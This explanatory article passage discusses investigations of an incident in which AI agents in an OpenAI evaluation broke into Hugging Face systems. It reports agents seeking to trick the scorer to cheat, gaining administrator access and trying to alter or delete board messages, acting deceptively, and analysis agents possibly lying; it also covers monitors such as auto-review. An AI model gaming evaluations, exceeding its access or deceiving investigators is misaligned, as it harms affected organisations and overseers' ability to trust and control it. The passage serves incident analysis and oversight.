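The message board has a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to change or delete messages but found no successful attempt. It considers significant alteration unlikely but can't rule it out. If the board had been copied regularly to a separate system, investigators could have compared the 20 July copy with earlier ones.

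There was also far too much text for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made several mistakes that METR took some time to discover. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an attacking agent had acted deceptively. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis agents lied.

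The parties also explain the attack differently. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat in the evaluation. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. All three agree that the aim was to cheat, but only a record of the agents' reasoning, though imperfect evidence, could show whether they were trying to steal answers or study the scorer.

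Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's account became more detailed as the company recovered more evidence. Its 16 July notice reported access to limited datasets and credentials, and the 27 July timeline added the sequence of events and more detail about what the agents had reached. Investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, but Dubach warns that this does not prove that no data left the system.

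### Did anyone run the attack again?

Neither report describes a replay of the whole attack. METR could not use the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented METR from testing how often the model would behave the same way. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still use them if the company allowed it.

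A faithful re-execution would need the model as well as copies of the software, the other agents' messages and the parts of Hugging Face that the agents attacked. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding much of the affected system, but its description of this work doesn't mention copying the machines first. Investigators can repeat individual steps in a copy of the environment, but nobody should repeat the attack against live systems.

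OpenAI ran auto-review, a system that uses another model to check risky actions before they happen, on a set of the recorded transcripts. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript. This resembles replaying a gate's decisions, with the usual limit that the agents might have acted differently if auto-review had stopped an earlier action. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

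OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim needs fewer assumptions because it concerns only the first alarm, not what the agents would have done afterwards. But if OpenAI adjusted the monitor after studying this attack, its success on that attack is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

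In a separate test, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Because these were new runs under different conditions, they are evidence about the product's safeguards, not about the cause of the original attack.

### What investigators need companies to keep

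*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses, and give them to investigators on request. METR has asked for much more, according to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares METR's requests with what it received in this case.

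| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What METR had for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

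METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could reveal much more about the cause than replaying a single run, but it would be very expensive for a large model.

The terms of investigators' access matter as much as the records. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions.

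Even so, METR published much more of the primary evidence than OpenAI did. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for including essentially none of the models' reasoning. A commenter on METR's report called for access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents. An investigator with those powers could choose which transcripts to examine and could publish evidence without the company's approval, but would still depend on the company having kept the records.
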